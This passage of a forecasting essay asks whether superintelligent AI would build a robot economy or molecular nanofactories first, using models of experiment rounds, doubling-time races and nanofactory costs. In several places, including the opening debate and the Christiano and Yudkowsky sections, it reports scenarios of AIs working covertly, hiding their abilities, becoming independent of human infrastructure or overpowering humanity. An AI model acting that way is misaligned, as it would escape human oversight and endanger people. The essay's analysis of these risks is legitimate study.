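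titotal thought the main obstacle was laboratory work. Research would go at a human pace if the AIs relied on human staff, and replacing the staff would require a specialised automated laboratory, which people would probably take more than a few years to build. Kokotajlo answered that the humans would only do the manual work while the AIs did the thinking. He expected a whole nation following the AIs' orders to build an automated laboratory in less than a year, or a couple of years at most. He added that he hadn't assumed the AIs would work in secret, which would probably make the task much harder. titotal still doubted that so many AIs would cooperate, or that so many people would keep quiet about the plan. Kokotajlo put off answering the point about leaks, and neither of them changed his mind.

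CBN's experiments have since made several of titotal's premises out of date. He wrote that placing even one pair of carbon atoms had proved too hard. CBN has now placed hundreds of pairs on silicon, so titotal's 60-year estimate reflects a rate of research that no longer applies. Philip Moriarty, who advised him, had said that routinely picking up and dropping atoms with a tip was far harder than pushing them around, but CBN's tools now do something very similar to picking up and dropping. Nobody has repeated these results on diamond or built a three-dimensional part, though, and nobody knows how to keep large numbers of reactive tools from spoiling one another. The new results therefore weaken the 60-year estimate much more than the argument that experiments limit the speed of progress.

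### Counting rounds of experiments

A simple model makes it easier to see what the two sides disagree about. Let *N* be the number of rounds of experiments that have to happen one after another, because each depends on the last, and let *t* be the time each round takes. Then

total time = *N* × *t* + thinking time.

Ten thousand rounds of one-day experiments would take 27 years, even with no thinking time between them. An AI that thinks 10,000 times faster than people could do 27 years' worth of human thinking during each experiment, so it would spend nearly all its time waiting, and thinking even faster would hardly help. Long simulations could add to the total, because their duration depends on the available computers rather than on how fast the AI thinks.

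A thousand instruments can test a thousand unrelated reactions in the time one instrument needs to test one. Running experiments in parallel helps much less when each experiment depends on the result of the last. If every experiment has two possible results, a laboratory could complete two rounds at once by running the first experiment along with both of the possible next ones, three in total. Completing ten rounds at once would take 1 + 2 + 4 + ... + 512 = 1,023 experiments, and twenty rounds would take about a million.

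| Change | Rounds | Time per round | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 1 day | 27 years |
| About 1,000 experiments side by side | 1,000 | 1 day | 2.7 years |
| About a million side by side | 500 | 1 day | 16 months |
| Better choice of experiments, needing a tenth as many rounds | 1,000 | 1 day | 2.7 years |
| Apparatus 24 times faster | 10,000 | 1 hour | 14 months |
| 1,000 side by side, better choice and faster apparatus | 100 | 1 hour | 4 days |

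The last row shows why believers in superintelligence expect a short testing phase. None of the three improvements is outlandish by itself, and together they make the work more than 2,000 times faster. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* more modestly forecasts that AI could compress decades of technological development into years or months, a speedup that any one of the changes in the table would provide.

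The model leaves out the time needed to build the laboratory. If the AI needed a thousand new instruments, each 24 times faster than today's, someone would have to design, manufacture and install them first. Kokotajlo guesses that this would take up to a couple of years, in which case four days of experiments would add little to the total. The AI might finish sooner by starting at once with slower equipment and replacing it gradually.

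Speeding up most of the work saves less time if some steps stay slow. If one round in ten still took a day, perhaps because it needed a fresh sample, and the rest took an hour each, the 10,000 rounds would take nearly four years instead of 14 months. A cleverer method can sometimes remove a slow step. For example, CBN once spent up to a month shaping a single tip inside its microscope, but now uses molecules that chemists make in bulk.

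Nobody knows how many rounds of experiments, *N*, it would take to develop a nanofactory. If *N* were 100, an AI could finish in a few months with ordinary equipment. If it were a million, even hour-long rounds would take more than a century unless the AI ran experiments in parallel or chose them better. Most of the argument about superintelligence and nanotechnology is over this number, though hardly anyone tries to estimate it.

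### Mathematics and laboratories in 2026

Recent progress in AI fits the view that the effort needed for reasoning has fallen faster than the effort needed for experiments. In 2026, AI produced major new proofs in mathematics, which needs no laboratory. A computer can check a formal proof, so an AI can discard thousands of failed attempts without waiting for a person to check them.

AI-run laboratories have made more modest gains. In *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), OpenAI described connecting its model to an automated laboratory at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. The model chose mixtures for making a protein without living cells, and robots tested more than 36,000 of them in six rounds of about 6,000, which would have taken nearly a century at one test a day. The cost of making the protein fell by 40 percent.

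That shows what parallel work can do, but it was an easy case. Thousands of small mixtures fit on standard plastic plates, and the robots already existed. A microscope that works near absolute zero is much harder to duplicate. The task was also to improve a process that already worked, while a nanofactory would need many processes that don't exist yet.

Automated laboratories can also produce results faster than anyone interprets them correctly. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy et al., 2023) originally reported that robots had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu et al., 2024) re-examined the evidence and concluded that the laboratory had discovered no new materials. The automated analysis had misinterpreted many of the X-ray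 measurements. Better reasoning could have prevented this, so part of the apparent limit on experiments is a limit on today's AI.

Protein design depends on experiments more than mathematics does, but less than materials science does. Researchers using AI still have to test their designs, but for some tasks they need to test only a few dozen or fewer. The comparison with mathematics is a little unfair to laboratory science, since far more AI systems have access to a proof checker than to a robot chemist. This gap might narrow as laboratories become more automated. *Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence* predicts that its argument will weaken over several decades for this reason, and names humanoid robots that could build and run laboratories as one possible cause.

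### Estimating one technology at a time

In July 2026, Denain and Ho of Epoch AI argued that people who forecast the effects of AI have thought hard about how capable it will become, but very little about how difficult particular inventions are. A nuclear weapon is much harder to develop than an axe, and the difference doesn't disappear because the inventor is clever. They propose that some researchers should take one technology at a time and work through three steps:

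1. Define the technology concretely.
2. State what the AI can do, how many copies are running, how fast they think and what equipment they control.
3. Estimate how long these AIs would take to develop the technology, or what resources they would need.

The method extends Drexler's approach in *Nanosystems*, often called exploratory engineering, which uses known physics to work out whether a future machine could function. Denain and Ho would add explicit assumptions about AI and vary them, asking, for example, how much sooner nanotechnology would arrive if AIs worked a hundred times faster than people instead of at human speed.

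Denain and Ho answer the objection that such work never succeeds with cases where it did. In 1903, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before a rocket reached space. Arthur C. Clarke described communication satellites in fixed positions above the equator about 19 years before they existed. Denain and Ho admit that they picked successes and that a full list of attempts might show a much lower success rate. Both examples concern whether something would work. Neither man could have calculated how many failed rockets would come first, and for nanotechnology the number of failures is harder to estimate than whether the technology would work.

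A first estimate could start from the 65 reaction sequences in the Nanofactory Collaboration's plan for diamond. Suppose each sequence needed 100 one-day rounds of experiments before it worked reliably. One instrument would take 18 years to develop them all, but 65 instruments could do it in just over three months, because most of the sequences could be developed independently. The later stages would be harder to divide up, because engineers can't test a motor before they can make its parts, or an assembler before it has a working motor. If those stages together needed 2,000 one-day rounds in sequence, they would take five and a half years, however many instruments the AI had. Both round counts are guesses, but they are specific enough for chemists and engineers to dispute.

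## Which would come first

Robots would keep multiplying while an AI ran experiments on molecular machines. Which would come first therefore depends on how long that research takes and whether it needs a robot economy to support it.

### Three stages

Davidson and Hadshar expect robots first. Their forecast for Forethought has physical production accelerating in three stages.

In the first stage, AI directs human workers. People might wear phones that let an AI watch and listen as they work and advise them as they go. The AI could use the same data to reorganise whole factories. Davidson and Hadshar guess that individual workers could produce about twice as much and better-run firms about three times as much. Former office workers who took up manual jobs could double output again. Davidson and Hadshar multiply these gains to get a factor of 12, which they round to 10, and expect this increase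 within a few years. One reader noted that metal and chemical plants already run around the clock, so better instructions would add little there.

In the second stage, robots gradually replace the workers. Early robots would often be humanoid because most equipment suits human bodies, and many would make more robots because that work would pay best. The third stage is nanotechnology. Once robots can't build large things any faster, designers gain by making the machines smaller. In a 2026 podcast, Forethought calls the last two stages "autonomous replicators" and "atomically precise manufacturing".

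The first stage comes before the second because it needs only better thinking. Davidson and Hadshar also expect robots to lag behind AI. A developer can run millions of copies of a new AI as soon as training ends, but producing millions of a perfected humanoid robot would take years. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that robot technology doubles in efficiency every one to four years, and AI algorithms every year or less.

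Lee is far more sceptical about timing but accepts this part of the order. In the Cotra and Lee debate, he says an AI could in theory run a whole society through people wearing cameras and earpieces, a decade or more before robots could do everything affordably. He thinks this would take tens of millions of people, because the jobs robots can't finish are scattered around the world. For example, if a mine in Chile needs a human for 1 percent of the work, someone has to be there.

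The case for putting nanotechnology last is weaker. The advantage of small machines explains why an industry would eventually use them, but not why an AI couldn't build them early. The better reason, mentioned in Forethought's introduction, is that some technologies may have to wait for the physical infrastructure needed to run experiments. But Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that AI might develop advanced nanotechnology before industry takes off.

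Davidson later told readers that the forecast wasn't meant to rule out skipping a stage. The forecast assumes AI no more capable than top human experts, so it doesn't directly contradict Yudkowsky and Soares.

### Skipping the robots

Yudkowsky claims in *AGI Ruin* that a sufficiently powerful AI with any reasonable channel to the outside world could easily become independent of human infrastructure. His usual example is nanotechnology. One of Forethought's readers suspects that an AI could build molecular machines in a few days with one laboratory. If so, human-scale robots would be useful to the AI mainly for speeding up that work.

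Superintelligence makes design much easier, and design is nearly all the work of making a molecular machine. The first one might weigh a trillionth of a gram. A robot economy consists mostly of steel, concrete and cable, and somebody has to mine, process and move the materials however good the plans are. An AI with unlimited ideas but little physical labor available would do better to work on molecular machines.

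Small machines could also be quicker to test. A robot joint that moves once a second for ten years makes about 300 million movements. A molecular joint running at a million cycles a second, the speed Drexler assumed for his arm, would make as many in a little over five minutes, so an engineer could find out the same day whether it wears out. But this helps only once somebody can make the part. At present, a robotics company can order a new gearbox from a supplier, while a chemist who wants a new molecular tool has to work out how to synthesise it.

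The same reader argued that even a bad molecular machine would be a powerful research instrument. It might waste most of its energy and need liquid nitrogen, a high vacuum, rare elements and very pure supplies. But if it could copy itself until it filled a beaker, the copies could try a billion designs at once. A machine that doubled every day would produce a billion copies in a month. Somebody would still have to give each copy different instructions and read a billion results. Biologists do something similar by attaching a DNA label to each molecule in a mixture and sequencing the labels of those that work, but nobody has an equivalent for dry machines. The argument is a good reason to expect fast improvement after the first self-copying machine, but it is little help in predicting when that machine would appear.

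Which comes first also depends heavily on how the AI became superintelligent. If it did so through better software on existing chips, it could start on molecular machines at once. If software progress stalled, superintelligence would have to wait for new chip factories, and robots would multiply in the meantime. Another of Forethought's readers thought the three-stage forecast made most sense in this second case. Cotra describes two routes to self-sufficient AI, one through humanoid robots and one from superintelligence to nanobots, and finds it hard to give the nanobot route a very low probability.

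### Robots first

Robots have an advantage because they already exist. Engineers know what to improve, such as hands, batteries and durability, and customers will pay for partial success, such as a humanoid that can do 80 percent of a warehouse job. An assembler that can do 80 percent of the steps needed to copy itself still can't copy itself, so its builders would need a sponsor willing to wait a long time.

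A technology can spread slowly even when the remaining steps are known. Six years before the debate, Lee wrote about Starship's sidewalk delivery robots, which then seemed about to spread everywhere. They were simple and, as far as he knows, needed no major breakthrough. The company has grown a great deal since, but its robots remain uncommon, perhaps because repairs and human helpers use up a thin profit. Lee expects it will take 10 to 20 years to get from a working humanoid prototype to between 100 million and a billion cheap, reliable robots. Starting from a thousand prototypes, that would be 17 to 20 doublings, or one every 6 to 14 months. This is close to the pace that Forethought and Binder calculate, so Lee disagrees with them largely about when the doublings start.

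Robots could also build the laboratories that nanotechnology research needs, but a laboratory needs good robots rather than many. A thousand instruments like CBN's inverted microscope, with five humanoids to look after each, would require 5,000 humanoids, less than a third of the number that manufacturers made in 2025. If people were willing to do the work, the AI wouldn't need any. A shortage of computing power is a more plausible reason that molecular machines might come after a robot economy. If designing the machines took far more simulation than existing chips could handle, the AI would need new chip factories and power stations, which require large-scale industry.

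In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano expects that by the time an AI could overpower humanity with nanotechnology, earlier AIs will have killed people in "more boring ways" or radically advanced human research. He agrees that an extraordinarily powerful AI might behave as Eliezer Yudkowsky describes if people were handed it by magic, but he points out that developers build AI gradually. He also does not think an AI could easily hide its abilities until it was ready, because training constantly rewards impressive results. He therefore concludes that an AI that could develop molecular nanotechnology would have predecessors that had done something slightly less impressive.

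This makes a sudden leap from ordinary technology to nanofactories less likely. It doesn't guarantee a robot economy in between, because the technologies that precede nanofactories might arrive only a few months earlier, which is barely enough time to build one factory. Christiano thinks the world could become unrecognisable within years of AI having large effects, with a real chance that it takes only months. He puts the gap between AI that only does research and AI in control of robots everywhere at less than a year. If AI improved that fast, the less exotic inventions could be designed long before anyone had manufactured many of them.

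Someone can believe in superintelligence and still expect a robot economy to come before molecular machines. Kokotajlo told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez that superintelligent AIs would be limited by having few ways to act on the physical world, so they would invest heavily in robotics and create a robot economy in months. He expects them to start by converting car factories. He also gives even odds that a million superintelligences could build a nanofactory within a few years, which is consistent with robots coming first because they would already be at work by then.

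### Forecasts with dates

Cotra's forecast, which Epoch AI quotes, has molecular nanotechnology arriving a "year or two" after superhuman AIs. If robots doubled once a year, their total mass would grow only two to four times in that period. Cotra's essay on self-sufficient AI, in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, gives robots a larger role. In that essay, AIs first use robots to mine quartz, make chips and maintain power stations, and "perhaps eventually" run inside microscopic machines that resemble bacteria and copy themselves within hours. The two passages are compatible if the robot period is short, and she does think AI companies would automate their supply chain within a couple of years of having AIs that could do it.

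*The future will be weirder than that* suggests that superhuman AI working 100 times faster than people could develop molecular nanotechnology in about five years, because humanity would probably develop it with another 500 years of progress. This assumes that every part of the research speeds up 100 times. If 1 percent of the research still ran at the old pace, the total would be about ten years, and if 10 percent did, it would be about 54.

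Projected dates for superintelligence have moved later. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* (2025) summarises the AI Futures Project's AI 2027 scenario as reaching superintelligence by early 2028 and automating most of the economy by about 2029. The group's newer scenario, *AI 2040* (2026), has superintelligence arriving in 2030 unless governments step in. A later date for superintelligence delays molecular machines more than robots, because ordinary companies are already building robots.

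### A race between two doubling times

A simple model shows how much such delays matter. The robots start with a total mass of a million tonnes (10⁹ kilograms), which is what the world's 5 million industrial robots would weigh at 200 kilograms each, and that mass doubles every year. After *T* years, a single molecular machine appears. It weighs 10⁻¹⁵ kilograms, about as much as a bacterium, and the total mass of molecular machines then doubles every *D* years.

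The robots' starting mass is 10²⁴ times that of the first molecular machine, a lead of 79.7 doublings. They add one more doubling for each year of delay, and another for each year that the chase lasts. If the chase takes *s* years, then

*s*/*D* = 79.7 + *T* + *s*,

which gives

*s* = (79.7 + *T*) × *D*/(1 − *D*).

| Doubling time of the molecular machines | Time to overtake if the first appears now | Time to overtake if it appears in 5 years |
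|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 3.3 days | 3.5 days |
| 1 day | 80 days | 85 days |
| 1 week | 1.6 years | 1.7 years |
| 30 days | 7.1 years | 7.6 years |
| 3 months | 27 years | 28 years |
| 1 year | never | never |

Both columns measure time from the day the first molecular machine appears. At one doubling a day, a five-year head start for the robots adds only five days to the time the machines need to catch up. The date of overtaking is still five years later, because the machines start five years later. At one doubling every 30 days, the robots would stay ahead for more than seven years even if the first molecular machine appeared today.

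When the doubling time *D* is short, molecular machines overtake the robot economy at roughly *T* + 80*D*, where *T* is when the first machine is built. Each extra day of doubling time delays this by about 80 days, so adding four and a half days has about the same effect as building the first machine a year later.

The weight of the first molecular machine matters far less. A machine a million times heavier would skip 20 doublings, which saves 20 days if it doubles daily and 1.8 years if it doubles every 30 days. Doubling every 23 days instead of every 30 would save about as much time as the latter. The robots' starting mass matters just as little. Starting with a thousand times as much machinery would put the robots ten more doublings ahead, which molecular machines that double daily would make up in ten days.

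Faster robot growth makes a difference only if it gets close to the pace of the molecular machines. If robots doubled every six months, machines with a 30-day doubling time would need 7.8 years to overtake them instead of 7.1. But if robots followed Forethought's learning curve, their doubling time would start at a year and halve after every three doublings. In a little over five and a half years, they would be doubling faster than once every 30 days. Molecular machines with a 30-day doubling time, started on the same day as the robots, would then have only a ten-millionth of the robots' mass and would never catch up. Machines that doubled daily would have overtaken the robots in the first three months.

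### What the race leaves out

Energy would stop the molecular machines from keeping up a constant doubling time. If they appeared after five years and doubled daily, they would overtake the robots in total mass at about 38 million tonnes. If each kilogram took 100 megajoules to build, growing that fast would then require 30 terawatts, more than the world now uses. Machines that captured 20 watts per square metre would have to cover 1.5 million square kilometres, about the area of Mongolia. After a ten-year delay, the robots would weigh over a billion tonnes, and overtaking them while still doubling daily would take more than a quarter of the world's land.

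Carbon wouldn't run out so soon, since 38 million tonnes is less than a hundredth of a percent of the carbon in the air. Collecting it is harder, because each kilogram is spread through nearly 5,000 cubic metres of air. The machines would probably also need elements that air doesn't contain.

The model also assumes complete closure, meaning that the machines make all their own parts. If ordinary factories had to supply a thousandth of the machines' mass, they would need to deliver about 19,000 tonnes of parts on the last day of the catch-up period alone.

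The two timelines are also linked. Robots that built laboratories, chip factories and power stations could bring the first molecular machine forward, so faster robot growth might shorten the robot economy's lead. The effect would be largest if a shortage of equipment was holding the research back, and close to zero if the delay came from experiments that had to be done one after another.

People might also choose a different order. *AI 2040* recommends that the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence by ten years. In their introduction to an interview with Kokotajlo about the plan, Rodriguez and Cox describe an economy that still roughly doubles every year, with only 8 percent of Americans in paid work by the mid-2030s. Ten years of that growth would make the economy about a thousand times larger before any superintelligence could start designing nanofactories. Slowing AI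 but not robots would therefore make a robots-first future much more likely. An AI might also hold back if it judged self-copying molecular machines too dangerous to build.

### What each forecast implies

Few people who disagree about the order give both numbers the model requires. The table fills in missing numbers where possible, using five years for *T* when a forecast has no date.

| Forecaster | First molecular machine | Its doubling time | Time to overtake robots after that |
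|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | after a fairly short testing phase | 1 hour | 3 days |
| Cotra | 1 to 2 years after superhuman AIs start inventing | hours | 3 weeks, if it doubles every 6 hours |
| Davidson and Hadshar | after a robot economy, no date | days or weeks | 6 months at 2 days, 5 years at 3 weeks |
| Binder | no date | several days to weeks | 1 year at 5 days, 3 years at 2 weeks |
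| titotal | probably more than a few years, even with a million superintelligences | not given | unknown |
| Lee | plausibly decades | not given | unknown |

Yudkowsky and Soares's forecast differs from Cotra's by a year or two at most, and either would leave robots too little time to become a large part of the economy. Binder's figures are for the energy supply of a nanotechnological economy, not for a single machine. If they are right, robots would remain the larger industry for a year or more after the first nanofactory, even if an AI could design one as soon as Yudkowsky expects.

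Lee's forecast favors robots less clearly than it seems to, because he expects capable robots to be late as well. If robots began doubling every year today, their total mass would match the dry mass of all living things in twenty years. If molecular machines appeared later than that, there would be little doubt that robots had come first. But if robots took decades to become useful, AI might become good enough to finish developing either technology before either was ready.

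If AI only matches top experts, a robot economy would probably come first. Manufacturers can already build robots by the tens of thousands, while mechanosynthesis has so far achieved four basic operations and produced no moving parts. If AI is far stronger, the order depends mostly on whether *T* is closer to months or to a decade, and experiments with a few molecular tools on silicon are weak evidence for either.

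## Whether molecular machines would displace larger robots

Molecular machines could exceed robots in total mass and still be unable to replace them. Bacteria already outweigh the world's industrial robots many thousands of times, but they don't build large structures such as bridges. To displace robots and robot factories, molecular machines would also have to make large products to order, and do so more cheaply than ordinary industry can.

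### Joining small parts into large ones

The usual proposal for making large products is convergent assembly, in which machines join parts into bigger parts in stages. In the version Freitas and Merkle describe, each stage joins eight cubes into one cube twice as wide. Thirty stages would turn one-nanometre blocks into a one-metre product, since doubling a length 30 times multiplies it by about a billion.

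Small stages can keep up with large ones because a machine half the size finishes each movement in half the time. Suppose the last stage takes 100 seconds to join eight half-metre cubes into a one-metre cube. A module that makes half-metre cubes needs 50 seconds for each, so four such modules produce eight cubes in 100 seconds. The same ratio holds at every smaller stage. An empty factory would finish its first product in about 200 seconds (100 + 50 + 25 and so on), or 300 if every stage had to wait for all eight parts. The factory would fill 16 cubic metres, so at one cubic metre every 100 seconds it could copy itself in about half an hour.

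This calculation covers movement but not energy. A cubic metre of solid diamond weighs 3.5 tonnes. Even at 4 megajoules (MJ) per kilogram, the optimistic figure for Drexler's desktop factory, making that much every 100 seconds would take 140 megawatts. Cooling would probably limit the production rate before the speed of the arms did.

Drexler's factory needs only ten stages because its machines join more parts at a time. Freitas and Merkle quote his example of a car built from a thousand pieces, each built from a thousand smaller pieces, and so on through ten levels of assembly down to molecules. In the list of capabilities that opens *Nanosystems*, which Rintamaki reproduces, Drexler makes a more cautious claim than the one-hour copying time. He says production systems can double their capital stock in under 10,000 seconds, or 2.8 hours.

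### Phoenix's nanofactory

Chris Phoenix, research director of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, designed a complete factory in *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* in 2003. He assumed a working fabricator, a programmable device that builds blocks about its own size, 200 nanometres across. Nobody has made such a device. In his design, about 140 million billion fabricators make one block each, and 19 stages of assembly join the blocks into a 10.5-centimetre cube. Interlocking ridges hold the blocks together, and the joints keep roughly half to two thirds of the strength of solid diamond. Products can leave the factory folded, so it could make things larger than itself.

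| | Drexler | Freitas and Merkle's example | Phoenix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly stages | 10 | 30 | 19 |
| Product | 1 kg, 20 cm across | 1-metre cube | up to 4 kg, 10.5 cm cube |
| Time per product | 1 hour | 100 seconds | 3 hours |
| Size of factory | about 1 kg | 16 cubic metres | 9.4 kg, half a cubic metre |
| Time to copy itself | 1 hour | half an hour | 9 to 12 hours |
| Waste heat | 1.1 kilowatts | not given | 200 kilowatts |

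Phoenix's overview gives 15 hours for a factory to copy itself, but his detailed calculation gives 9 to 12 hours, or three or four production cycles of three hours each. The shorter time fits his other figures, since a 9.4-kilogram factory that makes 4 kilograms per cycle needs three cycles to produce its own weight, and he allows one more to replace blocks damaged by background radiation. Fifteen hours is the low end of his range for making a factory twice as big.

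The three-hour cycle is a guess. Phoenix took Merkle's estimate that an assembler would need 28 hours to place a billion atoms, and assumed better controls would make it about ten times faster. He called the result "plausible, though not defensible".

Getting from one fabricator to a tabletop factory would take about 60 successive designs, each roughly twice the size of the last. Phoenix estimated a minimum of 40 days if every design worked the first time. If each needed a week of debugging, the process would take more than a year, though he expected most designs to need little new engineering. The blogger selenite0, who reviewed Phoenix's design, thinks the basic scheme could work but would need far more supporting equipment and couldn't copy itself so quickly.

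Phoenix's plan does handle the control of so many machines well. The fabricators stay fixed in a grid, and a small computer directs each group of about 8,000. A central computer broadcasts the same instructions to every group, so the groups don't have to coordinate with each other. Each early stage needs eight inputs but has nine, in case one fails. Free-moving machines would be much harder to manage. Phoenix discusses an earlier proposal called utility fog, a mass of tiny robots that link up to imitate solid objects. The fog would be weak for its weight, and Phoenix notes that nobody had worked out how to control or power it.

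### The case for dominance

A nanofactory could have a much shorter supply chain than a robot factory. Robot makers need magnets, bearings, gearboxes and chips from many specialised plants. The Nanofactory Collaboration expects most diamondoid machinery to use only 12 elements, mainly carbon and hydrogen. According to GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, Drexler thinks such factories could make everything modern industry makes, and more.

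The products could also be better. As Open Philanthropy notes, *Nanosystems* claims components with a tensile strength above 50 billion pascals, around 100 times that of ordinary structural steel. It also claims computers that carry out 10¹⁶ instructions per second per watt. A robot with a lighter frame and a more efficient computer would run longer on the same battery. Robert Freitas suggests in *Economic Impact of the Personal Nanofactory* (2006) that a two-tonne car might weigh 200 kilograms if it were made of diamondoid.

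Cheap solar power would reinforce these advantages. Freitas calculates that thin diamondoid panels on cheap land could supply electricity for about a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour, not counting storage or transmission. Each square metre of panel weighs about 0.7 kilograms and delivers 12.5 watts on average. If making the panels took 4 MJ per kilogram, as in Drexler's factory, they would generate that energy in under three days. If it took the 500 MJ per kilogram that Phoenix assumes, they would need 11 months, hardly less than today's panels need.

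### What a kilogram would cost

Advocates often compare nanofactories with farming. Merkle wrote in MIT Technology Review that potatoes are full of intricate molecular machinery yet cost less than a dollar a pound, because potatoes make more potatoes. The lowest published estimates for nanofactory products are near the same price, but the estimates cover different things. The lowest energy figure comes from Foresight Institute's *The Spiral of Capability*, a chapter of a popular book that Drexler co-wrote.

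| Estimate | Cost per kilogram | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Foresight Institute | about $1 for energy, tens of cents for raw materials | building a product takes about as much energy as burning the same weight of wood or coal releases |
| Freitas and Merkle | $1 to $1,000, with materials at $0.10 to $0.50 | mature technology; no development, distribution or legal costs |
| Phoenix | up to $20 for energy, unknown for raw materials | primitive fabricators; 250 kilowatt-hours per kilogram, including cooling |
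| Freitas | about $1 | $0.70 for raw materials, $0.10 for the machine, $0.20 for taxes, licences and financing |

Freitas's machine costs $4,400 and makes a kilogram an hour, running half the time for ten years. His estimate of a dollar a kilogram has no separate entry for electricity. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity would add 11 cents to the cost of each kilogram from Drexler's factory and up to $25 to each kilogram from Phoenix's. Freitas's estimate therefore depends on a nanofactory far more efficient than Phoenix's, or on electricity as cheap as he hopes to get from his panels.

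The cost of raw materials is also uncertain. Phoenix warns that very pure, complex chemicals can cost thousands of dollars per gram, although a factory that sorts its own molecules could use cheaper, less pure ones. Freitas's figure of $0.70 is below the $0.90 that American households paid for propane in 2005. Acetylene, which suits the chemistry better, cost about $18 in cylinders.

These costs would make nanofactories competitive for some goods long before others. Gravel costs a cent or two per kilogram, concrete around ten cents and steel very roughly a dollar. Freitas puts good shoes at about $100 per kilogram and a good laptop at $1,000. An 80-kilogram humanoid robot that sells for $30,000 costs $375 per kilogram. A nanofactory with total costs of $25 per kilogram could profitably make chips, sensors and the precision gearboxes that robot makers lack, but not concrete. It could compete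 with steel only where a much lighter part would do the same job.

### What limits the output

Energy would limit any attempt to replace heavy industry. The world makes nearly two billion tonnes of steel a year. Making the same weight of diamondoid at Phoenix's 500 MJ per kilogram would take about 30 terawatts, well above the world's total energy use. If diamondoid parts weighed a tenth as much as the steel they replaced, the power needed would fall to 3 terawatts. At Drexler's 4 MJ per kilogram, making the full weight would take about a quarter of a terawatt.

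Raw material is another constraint. Freitas expects a household machine to make 4.4 tonnes of goods a year. At that rate, machines in every household in the world would need about ten billion tonnes of feedstock a year, close to the weight of carbon in all the fossil fuel people now burn. The machines could recycle old products or take carbon from the air, but Freitas thinks governments might ban private equipment that turns air into diamond, because someone could shrink it into a free-living self-copying machine.

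Products that contain working nanomachines would also give off heat. Freitas estimates that Earth could tolerate the heat from about 10 kilograms of active nanomachinery per person, or 80 million tonnes for eight billion people. The limit wouldn't apply to passive goods such as beams or furniture, and slower machines would give off less heat.

Some useful elements are much more expensive than carbon. At the prices Freitas collected, making a product 1 percent silicon by weight would add $1.10 per kilogram to its cost, and making it 1 percent germanium would add $11.50. Designers could avoid some metals, but performance would suffer. Phoenix proposes graphite wires, which conduct about a fiftieth as well as a typical metal. To compensate, the design would use high voltages or carry power through spinning rods.

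Making products that need copper, iron or rare metals still requires digging up rock. Molecular machines might do some of the chemical separation, as bacteria already do for some copper ore, but excavators and trucks dig up that ore and pile it for the bacteria.

Large machines are also far better at transport. Pushing particles one micrometre wide through still air at one metre per second takes over 100 kilowatts per kilogram, because particles that small have so much surface for their weight. A loaded lorry on a motorway needs about 3 watts per kilogram. Tiny machines carrying a heavy load across a country would do best to join together into something like a lorry, or to build one.

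### Large robots as products

Nanofactories would therefore compete more with robot factories than with robots. Phoenix's design could make 80 kilograms of parts, enough for a humanoid, in 60 hours. At 250 kilowatt-hours per kilogram, the electricity would cost $2,000 at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. The robots could then lay pipes, install solar panels and maintain the nanofactories' cooling systems.

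Molecular machines would do work that depends on precision, and large machines would do work that depends on reach and weight. Robots already built would probably stay in use for a while, because their owners would keep running them as long as the robots' work was worth more than the electricity and repairs.

Molecular machines could take over more of the work of larger robots if they grew structures on site, as a tree grows without a crane. A tree gets its carbon from the air, so nobody has to deliver most of its weight. But a tree takes decades to grow large, and a bridge needs foundations in a particular place. Larger robots would still have to clear the site, even if molecular machines grew the beams.

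### Hanson's economic objection

Even very cheap manufacturing might change the economy less than its advocates expect, because manufacturing accounts for a small part of what people pay. In *Social Implications of Nanotech* (2003), the economist Robin Hanson put it at about 15 percent of the cost of most consumer goods. Only about a third of that goes on physical capital, such as machines and buildings. If nanofactories made this capital free, a $100 product would still cost $95. Hanson also argued that even if both manufacturing and design were free, people would still pay for more than 70 percent of what they pay for now.

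Hanson also objects that a machine that can make anything is usually slower and more wasteful than a specialised plant. *Five Nanotech Social Scenarios* compares manufacturing with computing, where general-purpose chips replaced most specialised signal processors. Mass production made the general chips cheap, and programming one was usually easier than designing a new device. Nanofactories would need similar advantages to replace specialised plants.

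He adds that products would cost little more than their materials and energy only if nanofactories were so plentiful that they usually sat idle, as home computers do. During rapid growth they would be copying themselves, so using one to make shoes would mean giving up part of another nanofactory. Some prices would also stay above cost. Freitas imagines a company charging $4,400 for a nanofactory that costs $10 to make, and assumes that customers won't be allowed to copy it.

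### Whether cheap AI labour changes the answer

Hanson's shares are for an economy in which people do most of the work. IEET's *Next Big Thing* quotes him as saying that 70 percent of world income pays for human labour, so anything that reduces this cost could have a huge effect. Capable AI and robots would reduce labour costs in design, shops, delivery and offices as well as in factories.

In *Nanotech*, an online exchange, Hanson estimated that physical capital earns about 20 percent of income, and the part used in manufacturing only about 3.5 percent. As a rough illustration, suppose $100 of spending consists of $70 for labour, $20 for physical capital and $10 for everything else, including land. If AI cut the labour cost by nine tenths, the total would fall to $37. Physical capital would still cost $20, which is more than half of the new total, but manufacturing capital would account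 for only $3.50. Nanofactories that could also make cheap lorries, warehouses and power stations might then save much of the $20.

His objection is therefore weaker in an economy with cheap AI labour, though AI and robots would have saved $63 before any nanofactory arrived. Nanofactories could save at most another $20. Scarce land would remain expensive, and Freitas expects people to use much of the money they save on home construction to bid up the price of good locations.

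Shares of consumer spending are also a poor guide to an economy that reinvests most of its output. Such an economy mainly buys machines, buildings and power supplies, so cheaper ways to make them would speed up its growth. In Binder's model, machine tools and steel are the bottlenecks once energy is free. Nanofactories that could replace either would matter much more than their share of household budgets suggests.

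How disruptive molecular machines would be also depends on production costs just before they appear. Hanson expects self-copying factories to give their first owner a large and sudden cost advantage. In a world of human workers and expensive robots, the owner of the first nanofactories could undercut makers of almost anything light and complicated. After ten years of robots building robots, most of those goods would already be cheap, so the advantage would be smaller.

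## What the order changes for the risk of AI takeover

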